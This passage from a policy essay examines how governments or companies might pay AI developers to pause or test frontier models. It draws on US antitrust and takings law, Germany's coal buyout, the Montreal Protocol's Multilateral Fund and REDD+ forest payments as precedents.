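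According to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the two agencies asked in February for comments on possible new guidance for collaborations among competitors, having withdrawn the old guidelines at the end of the Biden administration. Guidance only describes how the federal agencies intend to act, so it does not bind state attorneys general, as Felstead points out, or private plaintiffs like the subscribers who sued in September. New guidance would help with joint testing but would do much less for a company that wanted to pay a rival to pause.

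Only a statute could solve that problem. An existing federal law protects some joint research from the harshest antitrust treatment, but it excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead suggests amending it to allow temporary, reviewable restrictions tied to specific dangers. A law that required developers to stop at a given threshold would work better, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Congress could also tax frontier developers and use the revenue to compensate those that hold back. The worried companies would then supply some of the money without choosing which competitor to pay.

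### When a government owes compensation

The US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without "just compensation". The rule is strictest when the government physically takes the property. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay raisin growers for the part of their crop that it required them to hand over. If the government seized a developer's chips or model weights, it would very probably have to pay for them.

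Most limits on AI would leave the property with its owner and only restrict its use, and owners usually get no compensation for such restrictions. Courts rely on *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), in which the owners of Grand Central Terminal lost their claim after the city refused to let them build an office tower above it. Judges look at the cost to the owner, the expectations on which the owner reasonably invested, and the character of the government's action. Even a very large loss may not entitle the owner to compensation. When Los Angeles banned brickmaking in one neighborhood, a brickyard owner said his land fell in value from about $800,000 to $60,000, but the Supreme Court upheld the ban without compensation in 1915.

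Delay is an especially weak basis for a takings claim. In 2002 the Court refused to treat a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe as an automatic taking, so a law that postponed a model by a year would probably not be one either. A company might have a stronger claim against a complete ban on a capability, because *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) requires compensation when a rule destroys all the value of a piece of land. But the Court also warned in *Lucas* that new rules may make commercial goods worthless, and an AI model looks more like goods than land.

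Outside testers may learn a developer's trade secrets. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) concerned data that a pesticide maker had given to regulators. The US Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, and that the government could owe compensation for disclosing data it had promised to keep confidential. The government owed nothing for data submitted after the law had changed to permit disclosure. So a government can largely avoid paying for access by setting out the terms before a developer submits a model.

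The US government would mostly be making a political choice if it paid developers to delay a model, test it or leave a capability unbuilt. It has shown that it can restrict models without paying. In mid-2026 it used export controls to keep two Anthropic models off the market for three weeks, and it kept the power to pull them again, according to SmarterX. A developer that expects such orders should accept less money for restraint than one that doubts the government would issue them.

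### Germany's coal buyout

Germany has paid to close an industry that it could probably have shut down for less. In 2016 its Constitutional Court ruled that the accelerated nuclear exit was not an expropriation, but that the state still owed utilities compensation for some lost production rights and wasted investments. The government settled those claims for €2.4 billion in 2021. For coal, it tried to set the compensation in advance.

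The 2020 coal law requires Germany to stop generating power from coal by 2038. Two companies, RWE and LEAG, ran most of the large plants that burn lignite, or brown coal, so the government negotiated with them. RWE was to get €2.6 billion and LEAG €1.75 billion, in yearly installments. In return, they accepted a closing timetable and gave up the right to sue.

Hard-coal plants had many owners, so the government made them compete. Each owner bid the sum per megawatt it would accept to stop burning coal, and the regulator ranked the bids by cost per tonne of carbon dioxide the plant had been emitting. The first auction, in 2020, had a ceiling of €165,000 per megawatt. Owners agreed to retire 4,788 megawatts for €317 million, an average of about €66,000 per megawatt. Paying everyone the ceiling would have cost €790 million. The ceiling fell in later rounds, and the law allowed the government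 to eventually close the remaining plants without compensation, so owners who held out for a better offer risked getting less or nothing.

European Union law restricts government payments to companies because they can distort competition, so the European Commission had to approve the scheme. It accepted the auctions in 2020 but opened an in-depth investigation of the lignite payments in 2021. It doubted that Germany should pay for profits very far in the future, and it questioned the fuel and carbon prices in the German calculations. Both doubts concerned the baseline, the estimate of what the companies would have done without payment.

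RWE's behavior suggests that the doubts were reasonable. In 2022 it agreed to leave coal by 2030, eight years early, for no extra money, so it probably did not expect much profit from the 2030s. The Commission approved RWE's €2.6 billion in December 2023. In 2024 the Commission accepted a more careful arrangement for LEAG in principle. LEAG would get €1.2 billion for costs such as restoring its mines, and up to €550 million more only if its plants would still have been profitable after their closing dates.

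A payer could adapt LEAG's terms to AI by making part of the payment depend on how fast comparable developers grew, instead of guessing how fast the paused developer would have grown. That would require some comparable developers not to pause, however, and the payer hopes they all will.

Other parts of the scheme would transfer badly to AI. Coal plants have metered output and sell into a market with published prices, and their industry was shrinking. The entire lignite settlement comes to roughly a quarter of the $20 billion in first-year revenue that the hypothetical company described earlier would lose from a 90-day pause. Because there are only a few frontier developers, a government would have to negotiate with them, as Germany did with lignite operators. An auction would attract low bids from the developers that were furthest behind, since they have the least to lose. Germany could adjust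 for that by counting emissions, but there is no agreed measure of how dangerous a developer is.

### Liability relief, contracts and compute

Governments can also offer companies legal benefits. Liability relief is the easiest to tie to testing, and Texas has enacted a limited version. Its AI law, in force since January 2026, gives a company a defense if it discovers a violation through its own testing or follows a recognized federal framework for managing AI risk. The defense covers only that law's short list of offenses, such as building a system to encourage self-harm. Penalties are at most $200,000 per violation, far too small for a defense against them to change how a frontier developer behaves. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in Congress in 2025, would offer more relief by shielding developers that publish technical documentation from some lawsuits over professionals'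 use of their systems.

A company that doubts AI risk has little reason to value protection from catastrophe claims, because it doesn't expect a catastrophe. It may care more about ordinary lawsuits over bad advice or faulty code, and a government could offer relief from those in exchange for test results. But people sue over real harms, and this relief would remove some of the pressure to prevent them, so the government could get its test results while the company takes less care elsewhere. The relief should at least lapse if a company hides a bad result.

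The US government has also attached conditions to its purchasing, though not to secure safety limits. An executive order of July 2025 told federal agencies to buy only language models that met its standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered agencies their products for $1, so they evidently wanted federal customers for more than the immediate revenue. A rule favoring models that had passed outside tests would cost taxpayers little and might persuade companies to give testers access, but it would not persuade a company to delay a model that it expected to earn billions.

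Subsidized compute is a more awkward form of payment because it can free up the recipient's own chips for training, as chips given to a state can. Britain's AI Security Institute avoids this problem with its Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million announced in 2025 that gives grants and cloud computing to alignment researchers. The fund subsidizes safety work but doesn't require any developer to accept limits. A government could also give compute to outside testers, who need a lot of it to examine a large model properly.

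A government might instead obtain a right to intervene. When Nippon Steel took over US Steel in 2025, the US government approved the deal in return for a "golden share", which lets the president veto certain decisions, including some plant closures. A developer that needed approval for a merger or a data center could give the government a similar veto over releases. This would cost the government no money, but a government that doubts the danger would have no reason to use the veto.

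### Whether paid restraint protects the leaders

Ferguson's main complaint was that AI companies were asking for barriers that would protect them from challengers. In Allyn (2026), *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, critics similarly argue that a slowdown could consolidate the power of the leading developers just as many others are trying to catch up. The market is already concentrated. Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the dominant providers of general-purpose models, and CSET's *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* expects the industry to become less competitive because of the economics of building AI.

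Legislators can partly address this by exempting smaller developers. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies its main duties only to companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. But if a payer bought a pause only from companies above such a threshold, those below it could keep working and the leaders would lose ground.

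That answer allows leakage, because companies below the line could reach the capability that the payer wanted to prevent, within about a year if Gan's example of a follower with less compute is a guide. To stop this, the limit would have to apply to them as soon as they reached the line, so nobody could overtake the paused leaders. The critics are right that such limits freeze the ranking for as long as they last. The payer has to trade competition against safety here, and a short pause restricts competition less than a long one.

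Payments would also go to the richest firms in the industry, because only companies near the frontier have advanced development to hold back. The money would help those firms stay ahead when the limits end. Strict conditions could reduce this advantage, for example by requiring that shareholders be paid directly instead of the company. A penalty or tax would avoid the problem altogether, and a government that can pass one should probably prefer it on these grounds.

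### Staff who hold shares

AI companies give staff much of their pay in shares or similar stakes. If a pause cut a company's value by 30%, an engineer who earns $500,000 a year and holds $4 million in its shares would lose $1.2 million, more than two years' salary. The engineer could then join a rival that hasn't paused and offers a new grant of shares.

Staff can make such threats effective. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within days the board agreed to reinstate him. At the time, a pending employee share sale valued the company at about $86 billion. Loyalty to Altman was clearly part of the employees' motive, so the episode is weak evidence about the role of money, but a board that wanted to pause would have to take the same threat seriously.

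Financial interest doesn't decide everyone's view. More than a thousand employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", and one of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", according to Axios. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at maximum speed for much longer. But signing a statement is a much smaller sacrifice than losing a third of one's savings, and people who specialize in making models more capable may feel differently from those who study safety.

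If a payer compensates the company in full, the shares should keep most of their value and the staff should lose little. Partial payment is more difficult. Suppose a company is worth $500 billion, its staff own 15% of it, and a pause would cut its value by 30%. Shareholders would lose $150 billion in total, of which the staff would lose $22.5 billion. A payer that cannot afford to cover the whole loss could cover only the staff's part, so that people who would otherwise leave stay at the company. Outside investors would object, and might be able to replace the board.

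Companies can also prepare for a pause on their own. They can pay staff more in cash, buy back shares beforehand, or promise to make up the difference if the share price has not recovered by a set date. That promise costs nothing if the price recovers in time. A stock market listing also helps, because it lets staff sell some of their shares and depend less on one company's growth. Researchers have less reason to quit if they know in advance which safety project they would join, or if they get long paid leave. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy promised investors and regulators that the company would manage its finances so that it could support a pause, but this did not cover staff pay.

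The companies cannot simply agree not to hire one another's researchers during a pause. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe paid $415 million in 2015 to settle claims that they had made such agreements, and California does not enforce contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor. A payer can instead reduce the temptation to leave by bringing several developers into the same pause, since the rivals an engineer might join would be paused too.

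## The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, limits the production and use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. These chemicals include chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, and halons, which put out fires. In 1990 the treaty's members agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay much of what it costs developing countries to comply.

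### The London bargain

The 1987 treaty required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. Developing countries with low consumption got ten extra years and a vague promise of help. The treaty also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. Few developing countries found these terms attractive. Of the major CFC users among them, only Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela had joined by 1989 (DeSombre 2000, *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*). India and China still used little, but one forecast had them using a third of the world's CFCs by 2008. According to the environmental writer Donella Meadows, India's use was growing by 30% a year, and China planned to supply refrigerators to 200 million households.

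Both countries wanted money and technology before they would sign. India's delegate to the June 1990 meeting in London said that the original treaty discriminated against developing countries, according to the *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) by the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office. Another delegate from a developing country said that its CFC quota had forced it to turn investors away. Several delegates wanted fairly priced substitutes, and one wanted the technology for free. One also complained that rich countries wrote laws to stop the transfer of ozone-destroying technology but claimed they could not guarantee the transfer of safe technology.

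The United States nearly blocked the fund. On May 9, seven weeks before the London meeting, the administration of George H. W. Bush dropped its earlier commitments and opposed it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *CFC Fund Decision Showed Flaws in US Policymaking*. Time blamed John Sununu, the White House chief of staff. The administration feared that if it paid poor countries to protect the ozone layer, they would also expect payment for cutting greenhouse gases, which would cost far more. The cost of the fund itself was a minor issue, since the American share was only $25 million of an expected $100 million, as an official told the Associated Press in a story carried by the Roanoke Times (1990).

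After an outcry from environmentalists and members of Congress, the White House reversed itself again in June. Its statement (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990) set three criteria for such a fund: adequate scientific evidence about the causes and effects of the problem, strong evidence that the planned steps would solve it, and a reasonable and predictable cost. The White House also insisted that the fund set no precedent. In London, American negotiators made a last concession on technological assistance, according to a New York Times article reprinted in the Roanoke Times.

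The United States had a great deal to gain by agreeing. The economist Scott Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) cites official American estimates that the 1987 treaty would bring the country about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly from avoided skin cancers, at a cost of $21 billion. Even if the United States had cut its own CFCs while no other country did, the benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion. The $25 million to bring in India and China was small by comparison. The United States was in the position of the hypothetical state A, which would pay for B's restraint even if no other country contributed.

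On June 29 the meeting created a three-year fund of $160 million. Its terms, reproduced in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex IV*, allowed another $80 million as more countries joined. Britain likewise pledged at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers signed. Donors therefore would not have to pay the full amount for a treaty without India and China. Delegates from both countries said at the meeting that they would recommend the amended treaty to their governments. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and by November 1992 donors had committed $240 million for the first period, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992).

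A scale of contributions fixed each donor's share, which made free-riding harder. When the European Economic Community said it could not contribute as a body, the others accepted slightly larger shares. But donors could still pay late. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that in April 1991 the United States had paid $1 million of the $13.5 million it owed for the year. India Environment Portal's *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines* lists France, Britain, Italy and the Netherlands among the countries behind in 1992. Developing countries responded to the delays by asking for stronger terms elsewhere. The biodiversity convention of 1992 makes their compliance depend on whether rich countries deliver the promised money and technology.

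### How the fund sets a price

A developing country qualifies if it consumes less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person each year. It reports its past consumption and draws up a national plan to end it. In 1994 the members decided that any country failing to report its baseline within a year of the plan's approval would lose its special treatment. The rule gave governments a reason to produce figures that many had never collected.

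The fund pays "agreed incremental costs", which means only the extra cost of switching to safer chemicals. Suppose a factory makes 100,000 refrigerators a year. New equipment costs $2 million, and the substitute chemicals add $3 to the cost of each refrigerator. The Ozone Secretariat's list of eligible costs allows extra running costs only for a transition period, so if that period is two years, the fund counts $600,000. If the new production line also saves $100,000 in waste, the fund subtracts the saving, which leaves $2.5 million. The fund doesn't subsidize foreign owners, so if a foreign company owns a quarter of the factory, the grant falls to about $1.9 million. (The figures are invented.)

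A grant like this leaves the factory about as well off as before, so the payers keep most of the gain from the deal. In the earlier example, this would be like A paying B close to $280 billion for restraint worth $1 trillion to A. The payers can also base the grant on costs that engineers can check, such as the price of a compressor, instead of on how worried a government is about the danger, which nobody can check.

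The word "agreed" leaves room for bargaining, and the fund's staff review each proposal before the Executive Committee decides. At its third meeting, the committee shocked the agencies that were to run the projects by rejecting all their work programs as confusing and overlapping. The committee has 14 member governments, seven from developing countries and seven from developed ones, and tries to decide by consensus. Under the terms in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex V*, a proposal put to a vote needs a two-thirds majority overall and a majority within each group. If everyone votes, that means at least ten votes, including at least four from each group. Neither recipients nor donors can therefore approve funding or impose conditions without votes from the other group.

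Four international agencies carry out the fund's projects. The UN Environment Programme shares information, the UN Development Programme helps with feasibility studies, and the World Bank manages large investments. The UN Industrial Development Organization joined them later. A donor may spend up to 20% of its contribution directly on projects with a recipient country, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex IX*. Under the same document, the fund may not commit money it has not yet received, so a late donor delays new projects but does not leave a factory with a half-paid conversion.

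### Closing China's CFC plants

At first the fund paid for one factory at a time, which left a loophole. In 1996 China applied for money to convert a halon plant while it was building others to increase its total output. This was legal, because the treaty let developing countries raise their production until their own limits took effect. These countries had reason to expand, because higher consumption in the mid-1990s raised the level at which the treaty would freeze their consumption, and the fund would pay to convert the new capacity later.

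The committee refused to fund projects like this. It required countries to show that their total consumption of a chemical was falling before it paid to close or convert a plant, and it excluded plants built after August 1995. It also began to make agreements for whole industries, in which a government promised to reduce its national total and chose which plants to close. *The Multilateral Fund and China's Compliance with the Montreal Protocol* concludes that funding whole sectors was far more effective than funding single projects, because it closed the major loopholes.

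In the largest of these bargains, the committee agreed in 1999 to pay China $150 million to end CFC production by 2010. China had to keep its output below a limit that fell each year from about 45,000 tonnes. The fund paid $20 million at the start and about $13 million a year after that, through the World Bank. Auditors visited the producers each year and compared their production records with their stocks, sales and purchases of raw materials. If output exceeded the limit, the committee could reduce or withhold the next payment.

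The total came to about $3.30 for each kilogram of annual production, paid once. The price was low partly because CFCs were a cheap commodity and partly because the treaty would have required China to stop by 2010 anyway. The fund made separate grants to the factories that used CFCs, so $150 million was not the full cost of phasing out CFCs in China.

As with the monthly payments in the earlier example, neither side could cheat the other out of much more than one installment. China's bargaining power shrank as its plants closed, the same problem that made the AI payments collapse in Stafford and Trager's model. But once the plants were gone, donors had no lead over China to exploit, and they still wanted its cooperation on other chemicals.

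DeSombre, writing in 2000, called it an open question whether the large developing countries would phase out CFCs. China did so early, agreeing to a faster schedule for a small extra payment and closing five of its last six CFC plants on July 1, 2007. The remaining plant made small amounts for asthma inhalers.

### What the fund has spent

Between 1991 and 2025, donors pledged $5.14 billion to the Multilateral Fund, which approved $4.49 billion in grants and paid out $3.90 billion of that, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. By June 2026 it had approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries. The fund lists three-year budgets of between $450 million and $573 million from 1994 to 2023.

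In 2016, the members extended the treaty through the Kigali Amendment to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs and do not destroy ozone but are strong greenhouse gases. The fund's budget for 2024 to 2026 jumped to $965 million, and much of the new money was for climate protection, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on environmental talks. So the fund did set a precedent, at least within its own treaty.

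The members' latest decision, made in Kigali in November 2026, cut the budget to $695 million for 2027 to 2029. Only $360 million of this is new money, and the other $335 million is left over from earlier periods, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The treaty's expert panel had estimated that developing countries would need between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported during the talks. The secretariat calls the outcome adequate, but $695 million is at most 57% of the panel's estimate. Even in the most successful scheme of its kind, a recipient that depends on payments for a long phaseout has to expect the payers to become somewhat less willing to contribute.

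### Payment, trade limits and substitutes

The order of events is the best evidence that the payments worked. The 1987 treaty already included the trade restrictions and the ten-year grace period, but India and China stayed out. They joined within two years of the funding agreement. The trade restrictions put little pressure on them because they could make their own CFCs and could have supplied other countries outside the treaty. DeSombre warns that a separate trading bloc might have formed and undermined the treaty.

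Zhao and Ortolano, in *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, conclude that the fund played a key role in China's ratification and compliance. They add that China also wanted to look like a responsible country, and that the agency in charge of implementing the treaty wanted more responsibilities and authority. The money may have strengthened the agency's motive, since it gave officials projects to run.

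Trade restrictions mattered more for countries that bought CFCs or exported goods made with them. Taiwan's diplomatic status kept it out of the treaty, so it could not receive grants, but it cut its CFC use anyway to protect its exports. Joining was the obvious way for small countries that made no CFCs to keep buying them during the grace period. The fund may have paid some of these countries to accept limits they would have accepted without it.

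Barrett argues that payments and trade restrictions reinforced each other. Payment alone would have left rich countries free to stay out and let others bear the cost. Trade restrictions gave them a reason to join and stopped factories from moving to countries outside the treaty. But restrictions alone would have forced poor countries to choose between the cost of complying and the loss of trade, and the largest of them could have refused to join. With the fund, developing countries lost much less by joining than by staying out.

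Substitutes made all of this affordable, although companies had not yet developed them when the treaty was signed. DuPont, which made a quarter of the world's CFCs, stopped looking for alternatives around 1980 and resumed only in 1986, during negotiations for the treaty. DeSombre reports that many of the substitutes cost five to ten times as much as CFCs. Companies invested in them because the treaty guaranteed customers, as she and Joanne Kauffman had already argued in a 1996 chapter that called the fund a "partial success story". An American tax on CFCs, which rose from $1.37 a pound in 1990 to $5.35 in 1995, also helped.

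Rich countries' laws had already started the worldwide shift away from CFCs, so the fund did not cause it. The fund paid poorer countries to make the change sooner than they otherwise would have, before they built a large industry around the old chemicals. Much of the money went back to companies in the donor countries that sold the new equipment and chemicals, which probably made the fund easier for donor governments to support.

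### The CFC-11 violation

CFC-11 was a common ingredient of insulating foam. Countries had reported almost no production of it since 2006, and scientists expected its concentration in the air to fall steadily. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), Stephen Montzka and colleagues showed that the fall had slowed by about half after 2012. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%. Leaks from old refrigerators and buildings could not easily explain so large an increase. The gap between concentrations in the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened, which pointed to a new source in the north, and measurements in Hawaii suggested that it was in eastern Asia.

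*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019), by Matthew Rigby and colleagues, traced much of the rise to that region. They used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, which record a spike when the wind carries polluted air from the mainland. By combining these measurements with wind models, they estimated that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes more a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. Most of the increase came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Eastern China's increase accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global rise. The stations were too far from other regions to locate the rest.

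Foam makers probably used the CFC-11. Several Chinese companies told investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, that they used it because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives and made good foam. Foam traps much of the gas for decades, so emissions of this size implied new production of tens of thousands of tonnes a year, comparable to the output of the legal industry that the fund had paid China to close.

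China disputed the scale of the problem but increased inspections and prosecuted offenders. Emissions then fell quickly, and the treaty's members did not have to pay for a second shutdown. By 2019, both global emissions and those from eastern China were back to about their 2008–2012 levels, according to two further studies published in *Nature* in 2021.

The $150 million payment closed the legal plants, and there was no sign of new production for about five years. But it could not make CFC-11 unprofitable, because demand for cheap foam remained. Small producers could still earn money by breaking the law, and only the Chinese government could stop them. By then the fund had made its last payment for the closure, so it had nothing left to withhold. A payer that wants lasting restraint could hold back part of the money for years after the shutdown, or keep paying a smaller amount for as long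 as independent measurements show no violation.

The auditors had checked the records of known factories, which could not reveal secret ones. Scientists found the violation only because CFC-11 lasts for decades in the air and a few monitoring stations happened to be downwind. The members have still not filled the gaps in the station network, and at their November 2026 meeting they could not agree on terms for new stations. The air also contains more HFC-23 than countries' reports imply. HFC-23 is a by-product of refrigerant manufacture that a separate carbon-credit scheme once paid factories to destroy. The members discussed possible reasons for the discrepancy at the same meeting, encouraged each other to share data voluntarily, and asked the treaty's scientific panel for more analysis.

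### What carries over to AI

Several of the fund's rules would suit a payment for AI restraint. A payer could buy a national limit on computing power for training, as the fund bought a national limit on CFC production, so that a government couldn't pause one company and expand another. The payer could also refuse to pay for data centers built after a set date, which would remove the incentive to build more in the hope of being paid to stop. A committee split evenly between payers and recipients might reassure recipients, although China would want to know who broke a tie between it and the United States.

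The treaty also lets members tighten existing limits without negotiating a new agreement. A two-thirds majority that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries can adjust the limits, and the new limits take effect after six months, even for members that voted against them. Members used this process to turn the original 50% cut in CFCs by 1999 into a complete phaseout by 1996. A similar rule would help with AI, where the right limit may change within months, but a risk optimist would demand more in return for letting others tighten its limits.

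The scientific conditions are much less favorable for AI. The delegates in London generally agreed that the evidence left no doubt about the damage to the ozone layer. India and China had other priorities and objected to paying for a problem that richer countries had caused, but disagreement about the danger was not the main obstacle. The fund is therefore good evidence that payment can win over poorer countries that give a problem low priority, but weaker evidence that it can win over a government that thinks the problem is imaginary. If the United States considered a fund for AI today, the proposal would probably not meet the White House's 1990 criteria. US officials disagree about the danger, nobody has strong evidence that a given limit would remove it, and the cost is neither modest nor predictable.

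Frontier AI also has no substitute. DuPont could sell other chemicals to the same customers, so a ban on CFCs threatened one of its products but opened a market for another. An AI developer could offer customers an older or better-tested model, but not the one they would have bought if development had continued. The nearest equivalent to a CFC substitute would be a reliable method of making powerful AI safe. A company that owned such a method would have a commercial reason to support rules requiring it, as the makers of CFC substitutes did.

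AI chip production is at least as concentrated as CFC production was. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) estimates that about three factories make the essential part of all advanced AI chips. A payer could monitor those factories more easily than the many workshops that make foam. But chips already in use can do both harmless and dangerous work, so violations may be harder to detect than CFC-11, which leaves the same trace in the air whoever makes it.

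Compensating for AI limits would also involve much larger sums. Scher compares a CFC market of about $10 billion with Nvidia's stock market value, which was $4 trillion in August 2025, and guesses, with wide margins of error, that the AI industry is about 30 times as large as the CFC market. In 35 years, the fund approved less than a quarter of the $20 billion that the hypothetical AI company would lose in the first year after a 90-day pause. Incremental cost is also a poor measure of what a powerful state would want. The fund's list covers equipment and chemicals but not lost security, because no country expected refrigeration to affect the outcome of a war.

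## Payments to countries for keeping their forests

The Multilateral Fund usually paid for things an inspector could visit, such as a closed factory or a new production line. Governments that protect forests are paid for clearing that does not happen, which is less tangible. Rich countries have made these payments since 2008, mostly under a scheme called REDD+, short for "reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation", which grew out of United Nations climate talks in 2005. Clearing tropical forests emits more carbon dioxide than any other human activity except burning fossil fuels, and REDD+ is supposed to make forests worth more standing than cut down.

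Some of the money passes from one government to another, and the rest goes to private projects. There are more than 350 of these projects, according to Eos' *REDD+ Results and Realities*. They sell carbon credits, which companies buy to offset their own emissions. Each credit represents one metric ton of carbon dioxide that a project has kept out of the air.

### Paying for results

REDD+ pays for results, so the recipient bears the risk that its spending achieves nothing. Under the ozone fund, which pays recipients' costs, the payers bear that risk. A REDD+ recipient also keeps the difference if protecting the forest costs less than the payment. The payer doesn't need to know what protection costs or how the recipient achieves it, but does need to know how much forest would have disappeared without the payments, which nobody can observe.

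Suppose a province lost an average of 10,000 hectares of forest a year over the past decade, and a payer offers money for every hectare below that average. If the province loses 6,000 hectares the next year, it is paid for 4,000. The 10,000 hectares is the *baseline*, the estimate of how much forest the province would have lost without the payment.

A country might be paid for keeping 4,000 hectares of forest because it cleared 6,000 hectares when it was expected to clear 10,000. If beef prices had fallen, so that ranchers would have cleared only 7,000 hectares without the payment, then only 1,000 of the 4,000 hectares have *additionality*, meaning that the payment saved them. The payer also paid for 3,000 hectares that would have been kept anyway.

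If some of the ranchers then cleared 400 hectares in the next province, this *leakage* would reduce the overall saving to 600 hectares. Estimates of leakage vary widely. *Demystifying the Romanticized Narratives About Carbon Credits From Voluntary Forest Conservation* (West, Alford-Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers of 75 projects deducted about 7% for it on average. A separate analysis of the forest sector put the average at 39.6%, with individual estimates ranging from −10% to 100%.

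*Permanence* means that the restraint outlasts the payment. If a new government lets ranchers clear the 600 hectares five years later, the payer has only paid for a delay. Certifiers of carbon credits hold back some credits as insurance against fires and later clearing, but West, Alford-Jones and colleagues think these reserves are too small. The reserves also don't protect the forest once a project ends, so buyers may be "renting" the reductions.

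### Brazil and the Amazon Fund

Norway has been the most important payer. By late 2023 it had provided over 92% of the $1.3 billion that Brazil's Amazon Fund had raised since 2008 (The Brazilian Report, 2023). Brazil's development bank, BNDES, manages the fund. The amount Brazil can raise depends on how far each year's deforestation falls below a ten-year average, which the fund updates every five years (BNDES, 2018). Norway pays only after deforestation has fallen, and Brazil then spends the money on measures such as policing illegal clearing and protecting Indigenous territories.

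The ten-year average is simple and hard to manipulate, but it gave Brazil a baseline that was easy to beat. Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon peaked in 2004, and new government policies then reduced it sharply. Satellite records show an average loss of about 19,600 square kilometers a year from 1996 to 2005, and a loss of about 12,900 in 2008, the year the fund opened. Brazil was therefore a third below the baseline before the fund had supported any projects. Norway was partly rewarding Brazil for policies it had already adopted, although the money may have helped Brazil continue them.

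The arrangement broke down under President Jair Bolsonaro. In 2019 his government removed the fund's board, and Norway and Germany suspended their transfers, partly in response to rising deforestation, according to Agência Brasil. The fund approved no new projects for four years, and annual deforestation climbed from about 7,500 square kilometers in 2018 to about 13,000 in 2021. The freeze did not change Bolsonaro's policy. After Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva returned to the presidency in January 2023, the fund could again use the $620 million it still held, according to Table.Media's *Amazon Fund revived* (2023).

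Deforestation has fallen by 70% in four years, to the lowest level on record, according to the Norwegian government's *Norway provides NOK 600 Million to Brazil for historic low deforestation* (2026). Norway's latest payment brings total donations to 5.64 billion reais, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Noruega doa R$ 350 milhões ao Fundo Amazônia na COP 31* (2026).

Deforestation in Brazil has followed the country's elections more closely than Norway's payments. The fund helped governments that wanted to protect the forest do more, but a government without that goal was willing to lose the money.

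### Guyana before and after the payments

Guyana, on Brazil's northern border, has kept about 85% of its forest. In 2009 Norway promised it up to $250 million over five years. The payments would shrink as annual forest loss rose above 0.056%, the 2010 rate, and stop if it passed 0.1%. Norway first paid for satellite and aerial monitoring, which showed that small gold mines caused more than four-fifths of the clearing.

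Roopsind, Sohngen and Brandt (2019), in *Evidence That a National REDD+ Program Reduces Tree Cover Loss*, tested whether Norway's payments to Guyana reduced forest loss. They built a "synthetic Guyana" from data on other countries with a lot of forest and little clearing, including Suriname and Gabon, to estimate what would have happened without the payments. From 2010 to 2015, forest loss rose by 30% in the synthetic Guyana but held roughly steady in the real one, even though the price of gold had soared. They concluded that the program had avoided 12.8 million tons of carbon dioxide emissions. If Norway paid the full $250 million, that comes to nearly $20 a ton.

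Annual tree loss more than doubled after the payments ended in 2015, and by 2016 it exceeded the synthetic Guyana's. Roopsind and colleagues concluded that forest protection is not guaranteed without continued payments.

Guyana's government rejected this, according to Mongabay's *Guyana refutes findings that deforestation skyrocketed after REDD+ payments stopped* (2019). Its forestry commission used higher-resolution satellite images, which showed no spike and a loss of only 0.051% in 2018. Norway suggested that a severe El Niño had killed trees in 2016, and in the data that Roopsind and colleagues used, losses had returned to earlier levels by 2018. The spike is therefore weak evidence that clearing resumes once payments stop.

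There are also doubts about the earlier success. The economist Tim Laing told Mongabay that little of the money was spent inside Guyana during the five years, so it is unclear how it could have restrained the miners. The prospect of payment may have made the government stricter, or the synthetic Guyana may have overstated how much forest would have been lost without the payments, because it did not reflect newer mining methods that clear less forest. Roopsind and colleagues also found no satisfactory way to tell whether miners had moved to Suriname. Guyana has since begun selling carbon credits, and in 2022 the oil company Hess agreed to buy at least $750 million of them over about a decade.

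### Indonesia ends its agreement

In 2010 Norway promised Indonesia up to $1 billion, most of it for verified cuts in emissions. The following year Indonesia stopped issuing permits to clear certain forests and peatlands. In 2019 the two governments agreed on a first payment of $56 million for cutting emissions by 11.2 million tons, or $5 a ton. Norway had still not paid by September 2021, when Indonesia ended the agreement and gave the nonpayment as its reason. The two countries signed a new agreement in 2022, and Norway then paid the $56 million.

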